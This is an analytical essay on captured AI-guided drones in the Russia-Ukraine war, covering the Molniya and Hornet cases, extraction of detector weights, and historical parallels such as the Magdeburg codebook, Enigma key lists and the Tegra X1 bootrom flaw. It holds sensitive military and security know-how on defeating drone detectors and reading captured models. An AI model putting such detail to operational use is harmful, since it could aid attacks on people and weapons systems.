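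These experiments used classifiers and changes to pixels, so they don't show how a detector would perform against printed patterns. Training 50 versions of a detector at a little over $300 each would cost about $15,000, which a drone maker could afford. The filter may be harder to fit on a small computer that already runs a detector. Ding and colleagues also assume that the owner knows when a model has leaked. A drone maker knows only that a drone did not come back, so it would have to assume the enemy has the model and replace it on a schedule.

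Ordinary updates probably offer less protection than training a new network would, because a maker in a hurry fine-tunes the existing network and much of it survives. But such updates usually add new training pictures, which can fix the particular weakness the enemy has been using.

A net or a pile of branches, by contrast, hides the truck itself and doesn't depend on the details of one set of weights. If Russian engineers learn from a captured drone that pine branches defeat its detector, the branches will probably work against the next version too, until Ukraine trains it on trucks under pine branches. Ukraine has the same model, so it can run the same tests and look for the gap first.

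## What have captured AI drones shown so far?

Ukraine and Russia have both opened AI-guided drones that came down on their side of the front, and each has published part of what it found. Both have a stake in how those findings are received. Ukrainian officials want other governments to stop the flow of foreign chips to Russia, while Russian designers want to show that they can master American technology. An army that had copied an enemy's model would also have reason to keep that secret, so some of the most useful findings have probably not been published.

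### Russian drones in Ukrainian hands

The V2U, a small Russian strike drone, gave Ukrainian specialists an early look at a weapon that seems to choose its own targets. They found no parts through which an operator could control it, but enough computing power to run recognition software. In combat, V2Us flew through jamming, picked targets and coordinated in groups using visual markings. CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous drone in combat. Reaching this conclusion did not require the model's weights, since an examiner can see that a radio is missing.

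Examining captured drones can also cast doubt on a manufacturer's claims. The Russian company Kronshtadt advertised growing autonomy for its large Orion drone, but CSIS reports that Ukrainian specialists who took recovered Orions apart found none of the advanced computing hardware that onboard AI usually needs.

United24 Media's *New Russian attack drone hunts targets without GPS or human control* describes an unnamed drone that closely resembles the V2U and also carries a Jetson module. Observers first noticed it in strikes on the city of Sumy in February 2025. That June, Ukraine's Defence Intelligence found a Jetson Orin, which the V2U also uses, in a new version of the Shahed, a long-range attack drone of Iranian design. Khrystoforov's (2025) *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI* adds that this Shahed also had an infrared camera, whose images the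 module could compare with preloaded models.

In August 2026 the agency reported another Jetson Orin in the S-71M Monokhrom, a new cruise missile. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), its markings show it was made in March 2025, after Western governments imposed sweeping export restrictions on Russia.

Published findings describe the chips in captured drones in detail but include very little about the models that ran on them. CSIS counts 705 AI-related components from Russian drones and finds that American companies supplied 57 percent of the processors. These figures strengthen the case for export controls, whereas publishing a captured detection model would mostly reveal to Russia what Ukraine had managed to read.

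### The Molniya strike in Zaporizhzhia

The most complete account of a captured AI drone is of the Molniya, a cheap aircraft that looks like a model aeroplane. According to CSIS, civilian engineers and volunteers designed it at "garage" level, and the Russian state later financed the design and put it into mass production.

On 6 July 2026 a Molniya drone flying in a group of about six hit a wall near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. In the New York Times report *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) gives the Ukrainian explanation that operators had sent the drone to the petrol station and its software was meant to choose the exact target on arrival, most likely propane tanks.

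Air defence commanders first suspected this because the drones carried Nvidia modules and had no antennas. The files then supported their suspicion. Ukrainian officials said the module was unencrypted, so they could see the terrain images the drone used to stay on course. They also said they had examined code that showed which kinds of object its makers had trained it to recognise and attack.

It is unclear which module the officials read. Some of the AI drones that Russia sent to Zaporizhzhia failed to explode and stayed largely intact, and officials showed reporters the debris of two. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary by an independent Russian news outlet, notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article it summarizes. The readable module probably came from an intact drone, in which case the officials inferred the fatal drone's intended target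 from another drone of the same type.

The hardware is well established, because the reporters photographed the modules and Nvidia confirmed from the pictures that they were Jetson Orins. Kramer relies on the officials' word for the contents of the memory. The officials have an obvious interest in a story about Russian drones that choose whom to kill, but little to gain from falsely claiming that the memory was unprotected. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote CSIS's study of Russian drones, told the newspaper that the Nvidia module was the best proof that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI.

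If pictures and code could be read from the module's storage, the weights probably could be too. But neither the New York Times report nor the summaries of it mention Ukraine extracting the weights, running the network or putting it in its own weapons.

Ukraine may not have wanted the drone's network. It detected propane tanks, and the drone failed to steer around a building on its way to them. Anyone who needed such a detector could train one on ordinary photographs, since petrol stations aren't camouflaged. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described the drone as "trained in virtual reality", which suggests that its makers used computer-generated images instead of scarce footage from the front, though he does not explain how he knows. Ukraine is also testing its own target-choosing systems in Crimea, according to its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov.

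The readable files had more immediate uses. Air defenders can use the list of targets to see what to protect, and the terrain images show which ground the drone's makers had prepared it to cross. Local air defence officials say Russia has aimed its autonomous drones at recruitment centres as well as petrol stations.

Some Ukrainian units routinely study captured Russian drones. *Що бачить російський дрон. Українська РЕБ-майстерня зчитує коди російських БпЛА*, a June 2026 report by Матюшенко for Radio Liberty's Ukrainian service, describes a concealed workshop where electronic-warfare specialists examine the drones' construction, software and radio frequencies almost without a break. Their job is to stop drones, which they can do without reusing anything they find.

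### The Hornet in Russian hands

The Hornet is an American strike drone with a 2.2-metre wingspan and a take-off weight of about 15 kilograms. Its maker, Perennial Autonomy, belongs to Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Ukrainian units have flown it since the spring of 2025, mostly against vehicles on Russian supply roads.

In May 2026, Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics* relayed a report by Defense Express, another Ukrainian outlet, that Russian forces had captured a Hornet and taken it apart. According to the article, they did not gain the drone's advantage, because that lies in its proprietary software. The article does not explain what kept the Russians from reading the software, and a Ukrainian outlet has some interest in reassuring its readers.

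The software must have been on board, because a Hornet locks on to a vehicle from 300 to 500 metres away and dives at it by itself. That is why most jammers mounted on vehicles fail to stop it. If Russian engineers had the drone but not the software, the software had been locked, erased or destroyed. Or they may have read it without Defense Express finding out.

*American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026) is a better guide to what Russian analysts knew that month. To avoid helping Russia, the article uses only public sources: Russian analyses of wreckage and media reports. Russian analysts had identified the battery cells, the motor, the satellite antenna and the radio bands. They had also recovered enough warheads to tell that their weight varied from 0.2 to 4 kilograms. They put the drone's range at 130 to 145 kilometres, although Hornets had already struck up to 160 kilometres from the front.

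The inventory's only information about the network is what people could infer from watching attacks. For example, some Hornets had switched targets from a vehicle to soldiers on foot, so Shumlianskyi suggests that mobile fire teams might be on the list of priority targets. Ukrainian officials could read the Molniya's targets directly instead of inferring them.

Russia had enough drones to study. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026), a report for the defence publisher Janes, attributes that figure to an unnamed defence source. It covers the three months to early September, or about 110 drones a day, and the source said that most of the strikes used AI guidance. If one Hornet in a hundred came down in readable condition, Russian engineers could have collected 100 of them. Even a 3 percent chance of getting into each one would then give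 a 95 percent chance of at least one success, as long as the attempts are independent.

### What Dmitry Kuzyakin said, and when

Much of what Russians have said publicly about the inside of the Hornet comes from Dmitry Kuzyakin, the chief designer of a Russian drone developer whose name translates roughly as the Centre for Integrated Unmanned Solutions. Russian state media often interview him.

In June 2026 he explained why Russian jamming had so little effect on the Hornet. As Lenta.ru's *Стало известно об «игнорировании» американскими БПЛА российских средств РЭБ* (2026) summarises it, the drone uses optical odometry, estimating how far it has flown from the way the ground moves through its camera picture, so it does not need a satellite signal that could be jammed.

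Three weeks later, RuNews24.ru's *Вскрытие «Хорнета» шокировало* (2026) claimed that Russian electronic warfare had forced a Hornet to land undamaged and that engineers had opened it. The claim fits poorly with Kuzyakin's explanation but is not impossible, because the Hornet also has a radio control channel. RuNews24.ru is a partisan site and a weak source, but if the story is true, Russian engineers had an intact Hornet almost five months before they announced any success with its software.

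Also in July, Kuzyakin told the state broadcaster's news site that the Americans had left the choice of target entirely to program code. Фещук (2026), in *Эксперт объяснил принцип наведения американских дронов Hornet*, quotes his warning that such a drone might hit a bus full of children. But in October, according to Lenta.ru's *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли* (2026), he called the Hornet's "smart AI" a myth. He said the drone is given its starting point, its direction and the distance to cover. It flies to a road, turns along it, switches on its recognition system and looks for the types of object in its database.

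These statements can be reconciled, because a drone can choose its own targets with a simple detector. Kuzyakin's October description is a fair account of how that would work, and he was denying only that the drone reasons. But his emphasis changed with the subject. He presented the Hornet as a reckless killer when discussing civilian deaths and as unremarkable when discussing American technology.

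His July statement also conflicts with Shumlianskyi's report that the operator sees the detected targets on a screen and decides which one to attack. The Hornet may work both ways, depending on whether it has a link to its operator.

On 6 December Kuzyakin told the state news agency TASS that engineers had opened the Hornet's "brains" and seen how they were built. *Российские инженеры взломали мозг украинского дрона "Хорнет"* (Миронов, 2026), on the state broadcaster's site, gives the most detailed account. According to this account, the engineers used "neural-network hacking algorithms" and a flight simulation to put the drone into what Kuzyakin called a cybernetic sleep. In this state it flew missions and found and destroyed targets until the engineers fully understood how it worked. Kuzyakin said they had gained access to protocols and data libraries that the Ukrainian army used.

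Life.ru's *Сон разума* (2026) adds "data arrays" to that list. It describes the purpose as learning from American achievements and mistakes while developing highly autonomous Russian drones. Both articles repeat the same interview, so neither corroborates the other. A Russian ministry helps fund Life.ru.

### What the engineers may have obtained

A simulated flight does not show that the engineers have the weights. They could have left the Hornet's own computer locked, fed it artificial camera images and sensor readings, and recorded its responses. Or they could have copied the decrypted software to their own computer and run it there, which does require the weights. Kuzyakin's description fits either procedure.

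His list of what they reached is just as loose.

| Kuzyakin's word | What it could mean | What it would give Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Protocols | The format of messages between the drone and its operator, or between the camera and the autopilot | Better ways to detect or disrupt the drone, or to connect its parts to something else |
| Libraries | Ready-made program code, stored maps, or the list of object types | Knowledge of how the drone navigates and what it looks for |
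| Data arrays | Stored pictures, settings, or the weights | Anything from a few test images to a working copy of the model |

Neither article mentions weights or a copied network, or reports how many drones Kuzyakin's team used, which computer it found, or whether the files were encrypted. Kuzyakin could easily have supported the stronger reading by naming the object types, showing a picture with the detector's boxes on it, or stating whether the Hornet ever attacks without an operator's choice. He had spoken publicly about that last question in July, and engineers who fully understood the software should be able to answer it. The Ukrainian officials who described the Molniya gave more detail and let reporters photograph two of the drones, so their account is easier to believe.

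On the same day, the military commentator Yuri Knutov went further than Kuzyakin. Lenta.ru's *В России высказались о копировании технологий США* (2026) reports his view that the hack will let Russia copy American technology and adapt the Hornet's machine vision to its own military and space projects. This was a forecast, and nothing in the article suggests that he took part in the work.

Knutov also expects Russia to learn which frequencies the Hornet uses and adjust its jammers, but Russian analyses of the wreckage had already covered the radio bands by May. He describes the machine vision as technology the United States uses to study the surface of Mars, but according to the source Rozouvan cites, Perennial Autonomy developed the guidance system in-house.

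### Why it may have taken so long

Copying a readable file takes seconds, but seven months passed between the reports of a dismantled Hornet and Kuzyakin's announcement. Counted from the spring of 2025, when the drone first flew in Ukraine, the gap is about 20 months, close to the 23 that Tupolev's engineers took from Stalin's order to the first flight of their copied bomber.

The resemblance doesn't mean much. Tupolev spent his 23 months on manufacturing, and his engineers had flyable originals from the start. Nobody outside Russia knows when Russian engineers first had a Hornet in good condition or began serious work on its software. They may also have succeeded months before anyone talked about it in an interview.

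If the delay was real, encryption is the most natural explanation. Kuzyakin speaks of hacking, which implies some kind of protection, and CSIS found that encrypted software slows down rivals who copy Ukrainian drones. But no public source describes how Perennial Autonomy protects the Hornet's files, so this is a guess.

Damage probably also helps explain why months passed without a readable specimen. The Hornet carries a warhead of up to 4.5 kilograms and has a programmable self-destruct mode, which Shumlianskyi notes can work differently across configurations. But warheads sometimes fail, and with more than 10,000 flights in three months, some computers should have survived. Damage could be the whole explanation only if the self-destruct mode worked nearly every time.

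Frequent design changes may also have slowed the engineers. According to Russian industry sources that Shumlianskyi cites, the Hornet serves as a test platform, and its maker quickly uses lessons from combat in new versions. An engineer who had found a way into a drone from the spring might have had to start again with one from the autumn.

Russia may also have felt little urgency to copy the Hornet's detector, because it is designed to detect Russian vehicles. The Russian company ZALA Aero has reportedly retrained the networks of its Lancet strike drone on larger and better sets of images. The Lancet can strike weak points on many kinds of vehicle, so CSIS infers that these images include both Ukrainian and Western-made equipment. A Russian designer would learn more about attacking Ukrainian vehicles from ZALA than from a captured Hornet.

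The captured drone would be more useful for learning how to hide Russian trucks, especially since Russian observers say nets over supply roads do not stop Hornets. Kuzyakin did not mention this purpose, but it would explain the simulated flights even if his engineers never intended to copy the model.

### Whether anyone has used a captured model

No account published by 6 December 2026 shows either army using a neural network taken from the other's drone. This is weaker evidence against copying than it would be for hardware, because stolen weights don't change how a drone looks. Anyone who saw a Tu-4 next to a B-29 could tell where its shape came from.

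The original owner could check for copying by capturing the suspect drone, reading its weights and comparing them with the original files. An exact copy would have the same checksum. A fine-tuned copy would not, but most of its weights would probably still be close to the originals, which is very unlikely for two networks trained independently from scratch.

If both sides started from the same public detector, their weights would resemble each other without any theft, so an examiner would have to check whether the suspect network is closer to the owner's version than to the public one. Neither army has published such a comparison. Ukraine could have made one with an unencrypted module like the Molniya's, but encryption on a Russian drone would hide a stolen model just as it hides a Russian one.

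## Which earlier captures are better guides?

A captured codebook is a better guide to a captured AI model than Tupolev's bomber is, because anyone who gets hold of a codebook or a file of weights can copy it exactly without knowing how it was made. Captures from the two world wars have much fuller public records, including what the captors did next, than familiar later cases such as the American spy ship USS Pueblo, which North Korea seized in 1968, and the EP-3 surveillance aircraft that made an emergency landing in China in 2001.

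### The Magdeburg's codebook

On 26 August 1914 the German cruiser Magdeburg ran aground in fog off a Russian island at the mouth of the Gulf of Finland. The ship carried four copies of the navy's main codebook. In the historian David Kahn's account on HistoryNet, the crew burned one, threw one overboard and lost track of another while abandoning ship. A Russian officer found the fourth, which had been forgotten in a locker in the captain's cabin.

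The book listed a three-letter group next to each German word, so that OAX meant "Oktober". Russia gave the original to Britain, its ally, and made a copy for itself. Other histories say that the Russians recovered two more copies and kept those. The copying and some muddled arrangements delayed the book's departure until 30 September. Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the British navy, received it on 13 October, 48 days after the Magdeburg ran aground.

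British codebreakers had been collecting German messages since the war began but had not read any. Even with the codebook, most messages still came out as gibberish, because German operators replaced each letter of the code groups with another before sending them, so OAX might go out as JVM. The codebreakers worked out these substitutions by early November, about three weeks after the book arrived.

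They also depended on stations that could pick up the messages and on officers who asked sensible questions. On 31 May 1916 an officer asked the codebreakers where the call sign DK was, and they correctly told him that it was in a German harbour. They knew that the German flagship gave this call sign to a shore station whenever it went to sea, but he was unpleasant to them and they didn't tell him this. The Admiralty, the navy's headquarters, therefore told the British commander that the flagship was still in port, about three hours before he met the German fleet at Jutland.

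The book was still very valuable. *In the Shadow of Ultra* (Bird and Hines, 2018) cites a finding that the codebreakers gave the fleet 24 hours' notice of all but one German sortie between December 1914 and the end of the war. Germany did not issue new signal books until the summer of 1917. By then the codebreakers knew the system so well that they could rebuild most of a new book from intercepted messages in about two months.

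German officers had reasons to worry much earlier. Prince Heinrich of Prussia, who commanded in the Baltic, thought the Russians probably had the codebook. But the book was very large, every ship needed a new one, and the navy trusted the letter substitution to protect its messages. The navy also had another explanation for British successes. Both countries could locate a ship by taking bearings on its radio signals, and the Germans believed that British stations did this better than their own.

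The Admiralty encouraged that belief by attributing intelligence to "directionals", meaning radio bearings, in its messages to the fleet. Outside the Admiralty, only three admirals and a commodore officially knew about the codebreaking. 1914-1918-online's *Room 40* explains that British leaders also worried that protecting every threatened ship would give the secret away. A secret German study concluded in 1934 that the navy had been "practically playing with an open hand" in 1915.

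Germany reacted much faster once it had proof. In 1925 Amos Peaslee, an American lawyer seeking compensation for wartime sabotage, copied 264 of the decoded messages in London, and in 1927 he gave them to the German government as evidence. *The Room 40 Compromise* (1960), an internal NSA history, reports that Germany began an urgent programme to improve its ciphers within weeks of that disclosure. It also credits the programme with the plugboard that made the Enigma cipher machine much harder to break. The history argues that governments should never reveal such successes, and it may overstate the disclosure's effect on Enigma, but it cites captured German documents as evidence of the sudden urgency.

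An army that captures a detector to learn what enemy drones will miss is in much the same position as the British codebreakers. Every German warship used the same codebook, and every drone in a batch carries the same weights, so one loss is enough to expose them all. The advantage also lasts only while the owner keeps using what the enemy has studied, which is a good reason to keep quiet. Dmitry Kuzyakin gave the Hornet's maker a reason to change the software when he told a news agency that his engineers had opened the Hornet. Perhaps the engineers had learned little that a new version would make useless, or Russia valued the publicity more.

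The comparison fails for an army that wants to use the model on its own aircraft. The codebook was useful only for reading German messages, so it would have lost its military value once Germany stopped using it. A copied detector keeps finding trucks even after its original owner replaces it.

### Keys with an expiry date

During the Second World War the German navy used Enigma, a machine that scrambled letters with rotating wheels called rotors. Operators put three rotors from a set of eight into the machine in a certain order, which gave 8 × 7 × 6 = 336 possible orders before counting the machine's other settings. Printed lists gave each day's settings for a month. Anyone with the right kind of machine and the current list could read the messages as easily as the German operators could.

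*Captured Kriegsmarine Enigma Documents at Bletchley Park* (Erskine, 2008) reproduces a wartime inventory of the papers that British sailors took from German vessels. In May 1941 they took the June Enigma settings from the weather ship München, and on 28 June they took the July settings from another weather ship, the Lauenburg. The two lists reached the codebreakers at Bletchley Park on 10 May and 2 July. On 1 June, the first day the June list applied, the codebreakers sent the Admiralty a translated message within a few hours of its transmission.

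The value of such a list depended on when it arrived. München's arrived three weeks early, so it covered the whole of June, while Lauenburg's arrived with 30 of its 31 days left. A list for April, from the submarine U-110, arrived on 13 May. The codebreakers could no longer use it to read new messages, but they could read the stored messages for all of April. They had worked out the settings for only nine of those days by themselves.

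The June list also helped the codebreakers after it expired. For each message, an operator had to tell the receiver where to start the rotors, and used a set of tables to disguise this information. The navy replaced those tables on 15 June. Because the codebreakers could already read June's messages, they rebuilt the new tables easily. With the tables, they could use a statistical method that cut the 336 possible rotor orders to between 3 and 60. They generally had one search machine available, which tested about 50 orders a day, so testing all 336 would have taken nearly a week.

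Then the supply of useful papers ran out. On 20 January 1942 the German navy replaced a weather-report codebook that had helped the codebreakers guess what some messages said. On 1 February the Atlantic submarines began using an Enigma with a fourth rotor. The codebreakers had already worked out the new rotor's wiring, but they still could not read these submarines' messages until 13 December.

The codebreakers regained access to the messages using papers from U-559, which the British had forced to the surface in the Mediterranean on 30 October. Three men recovered two codebooks, including the new weather book, before the submarine sank. Two of the men, Anthony Fasson and Colin Grazier, drowned trying to bring out what was almost certainly the cipher machine, which the codebreakers did not need. When the weather book expired in March 1943, the codebreakers feared they might be unable to read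 the messages for months, but the other book from U-559 let them resume within nine days.

The German navy had an emergency procedure for suspected losses. When headquarters sent a code word, operators changed their printed settings by adding certain numbers to them. Erskine explains that this caused the codebreakers little trouble if they knew the original settings. They had to test at most 208 combinations, from 8 rotor orders and 26 versions of the plugboard. A drone maker that responds to a capture by lightly fine-tuning the same network takes a similar risk.

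Changing the Enigma settings every month protected Germany even when it did not know a list was missing. A drone maker can do the same by changing its key with each version, or by programming modules to stop working after a certain date. But captors who have already extracted the weights can run them with their own software, which doesn't check the date. The old Enigma lists stopped being useful only because German operators everywhere switched to the next list.

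### Locks in millions of homes

Games console makers face a problem closer to a drone maker's. They sell a locked computer to millions of people, some of whom want to unlock it. Nintendo built its Switch console around Nvidia's Tegra X1, a chip that Nvidia also used in an early Jetson module.

Temkin's *Vulnerability Disclosure* describes a flaw in the chip's permanent start-up program. In recovery mode, the program accepts instructions over a USB cable and can take in more data than it has set aside room for, so the excess overwrites neighbouring memory. Someone connected by the cable can use this to run their own program on the chip before its locks take effect, and then read out secrets stored permanently in the chip.

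In April 2018, Tom's Hardware's *Reported Nvidia Tegra X1-Based Vulnerability Affects Every Nintendo Switch Made To Date* said that several groups had found the flaw. One of them, fail0verflow, said it had been first. Temkin had planned to publish the details on 15 June, according to SecurityWeek, but they came out on 24 April, about 13 months after the Switch went on sale.

It isn't surprising that several groups found the same flaw, because the formula for many captured drones also applies to many attackers. If 1,000 skilled hobbyists work independently and each has a 0.5 percent chance of finding a way in, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99 percent. An army has fewer people working on an enemy's drone, but if the drone contains a commodity chip, the army can also use what hobbyists publish about that chip.

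Nintendo could not rewrite the start-up program in consoles it had already sold, and Android Authority noted that a fix would require changes in manufacturing. Cisco (2018), which used the same chip in some of its products, issued a software update that permanently disabled the recovery mode. Such an update protects owners who install it before they lose a device, but it doesn't stop a customer who refuses it because they want to break into the device. An enemy who has captured a drone would refuse it too.

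Nintendo's remaining defence was the law, which a drone maker cannot use to have enemy engineers arrested. The group Team Xecuter sold devices that let people play pirated games on the Switch and other consoles, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Members of Notorious Videogame Piracy Group “Team Xecuter” in Custody*. A court in Seattle later sentenced one of the group's leading members, Gary Bowser, to 40 months in prison. The department put games companies' losses at more than $65 million.

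But unlike Nintendo, a drone maker can stop using a broken module and put its next model only on a different one. New Switch games had to run on the flawed consoles that customers already owned, so the flaw threatened even unreleased games. Changing modules takes money and time, and the old module still exposes every model that has flown on it.

Film companies could change their keys more easily than Nintendo could change its chips. They encrypted films on HD DVD and Blu-ray discs, but every player had to decrypt them. In February 2007 a hobbyist published a 16-byte key that, together with a number from each disc, unlocked the films then on sale. The body that ran the system changed the key for new discs. Hobbyists reported finding the new key in May, before the first of those discs went on sale.

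Even if the new key had stayed secret, it could not have protected the old discs, because nobody could recall them or the published key. Similarly, encrypting a drone's next model with a new key does not protect the model that the enemy has already decrypted.

### An Iranian drone made in Arizona

All of these cases concern information, but a rival can also copy some machines quickly. An American company produced the LUCAS drone from a captured one with far less effort than the Tu-4 required.

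The original is the Shahed-136, a propeller-driven Iranian drone with a triangular wing that flies to a target and explodes. Russia has used it heavily against Ukraine. According to Defense-Aerospace's *Marines Test LUCAS Shahed-136-Style One-Way Attack Drones at Yuma* (2025), American officials confirmed that the new design came from a damaged Shahed that the United States had obtained years earlier. Bloomberg Government's *US Deploys Cheap Attack Drone Copied From Iranian Technology* (2025) identifies the builder as SpektreWorks, an Arizona company.

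Sandboxx reports that SpektreWorks first built the copy as a target, so that American troops could practise shooting down Shaheds. Officials then realised that a cheap imitation would also make a useful weapon, and about 12 months of development and testing followed. SOAA's *The Rise of America's LUCAS Drone* gives 18 months, possibly because it counts from an earlier starting point. The Pentagon showed the drone in July 2025, and a squadron was in the Middle East by December. American forces first used it in combat on 28 February 2026, in strikes on Iran. Each drone cost about $35,000, according to DroneXL (2026).

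LUCAS took less time than the Tu-4 and needed only a tiny fraction of the people. Counting from when the United States obtained the damaged Shahed, the copy took years, but most of that time seems to have passed before anyone wanted a copy.

It is also a looser copy than the Tu-4. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, described it only as "modeled after" the Shahed, according to Air Data News. Its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, told reporters that US forces had captured a Shahed and "pulled the guts out" before sending it to the United States. He was joking about the "Made in America" label, so this is weak evidence about the engineering. But if American electronics replaced the Iranian ones, SpektreWorks copied the part of the Shahed that anyone can see and measure, and bought or built the rest. It did not have to reproduce any part exactly, because a cheap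 drone that flies once can be slightly heavier or slower than the original and still work.

The United States' success in copying the Shahed is some evidence of what a weaker country could do, even though the United States has the strongest aerospace industry in the world. Building a Shahed does not require such an industry, since Iran designed and built the original under heavy sanctions. Rivals in Ukraine also quickly replicate each other's drone hardware, which suggests that a country does not need to be a great aerospace power to make small drones.

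### Where the difficulty lies

The Shahed and the B-29 are both aircraft that a captor could measure. But the B-29 depended on American industry, while the Shahed depends much less on industry that only its makers have. Other countries already make and sell small engines, satellite-navigation receivers and plastic wings.

A captured object is easier to copy when the hard part is in the object itself, or when the copier can buy what the object doesn't reveal how to make. Training a detector is difficult, but the file contains the result. A Jetson is far harder to build than anything in a Shahed, and capturing one does not show anyone how to make it. The copier can still use Jetsons without knowing how to make them, as long as resellers have more.

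Captured digital things can also be hard to use. A network trained for one radar is of little use without a similar radar, and a perfect copy of an expired Enigma key list cannot decrypt new messages.

The table sets the cases beside the weights of a small drone's detector.

| What the captor got | Time to a useful copy | Cost of each further copy | What else the captor needed | How the owner could end the advantage |
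|---|---|---|---|---|
| German naval codebook, 1914 | About ten weeks, including transport and the letter substitutions | A clerk's time | Listening stations, German speakers and officers who used the results | Issue a new book, which Germany did in 1917 |
| Enigma settings, 1941 | Days, mostly for transport | Almost nothing | A matching machine and intercepted messages | Wait for the list to expire at the end of the month |
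| Way into the Switch, 2018 | About 13 months from launch to publication | A cable and a small program | A console with the flaw | Change the chip in new consoles; the old ones stayed open |
| Key for film discs, 2007 | Seconds, once someone had published it | Nothing | The disc and a computer | Use a new key on new discs; the old ones stayed open |
| Shahed-136, copied as LUCAS | 12 to 18 months | About $35,000 | Engines, electronics and a workshop | Nothing; Iran could only improve its defences |
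| Weights of a drone's detector | From an afternoon to many months for extraction, then seconds | Almost nothing | A suitable chip, camera and drone, and pictures of the captor's own enemy | Change the model, which spoils what the enemy has learned about its weaknesses but doesn't stop the copy from working |

Iran could not take its design back, but it had built thousands of Shaheds and knew what tends to bring them down. Similarly, if a captor flies a stolen detector unchanged, the owner can test its own copy to find out which vehicles the captor's copy will miss.
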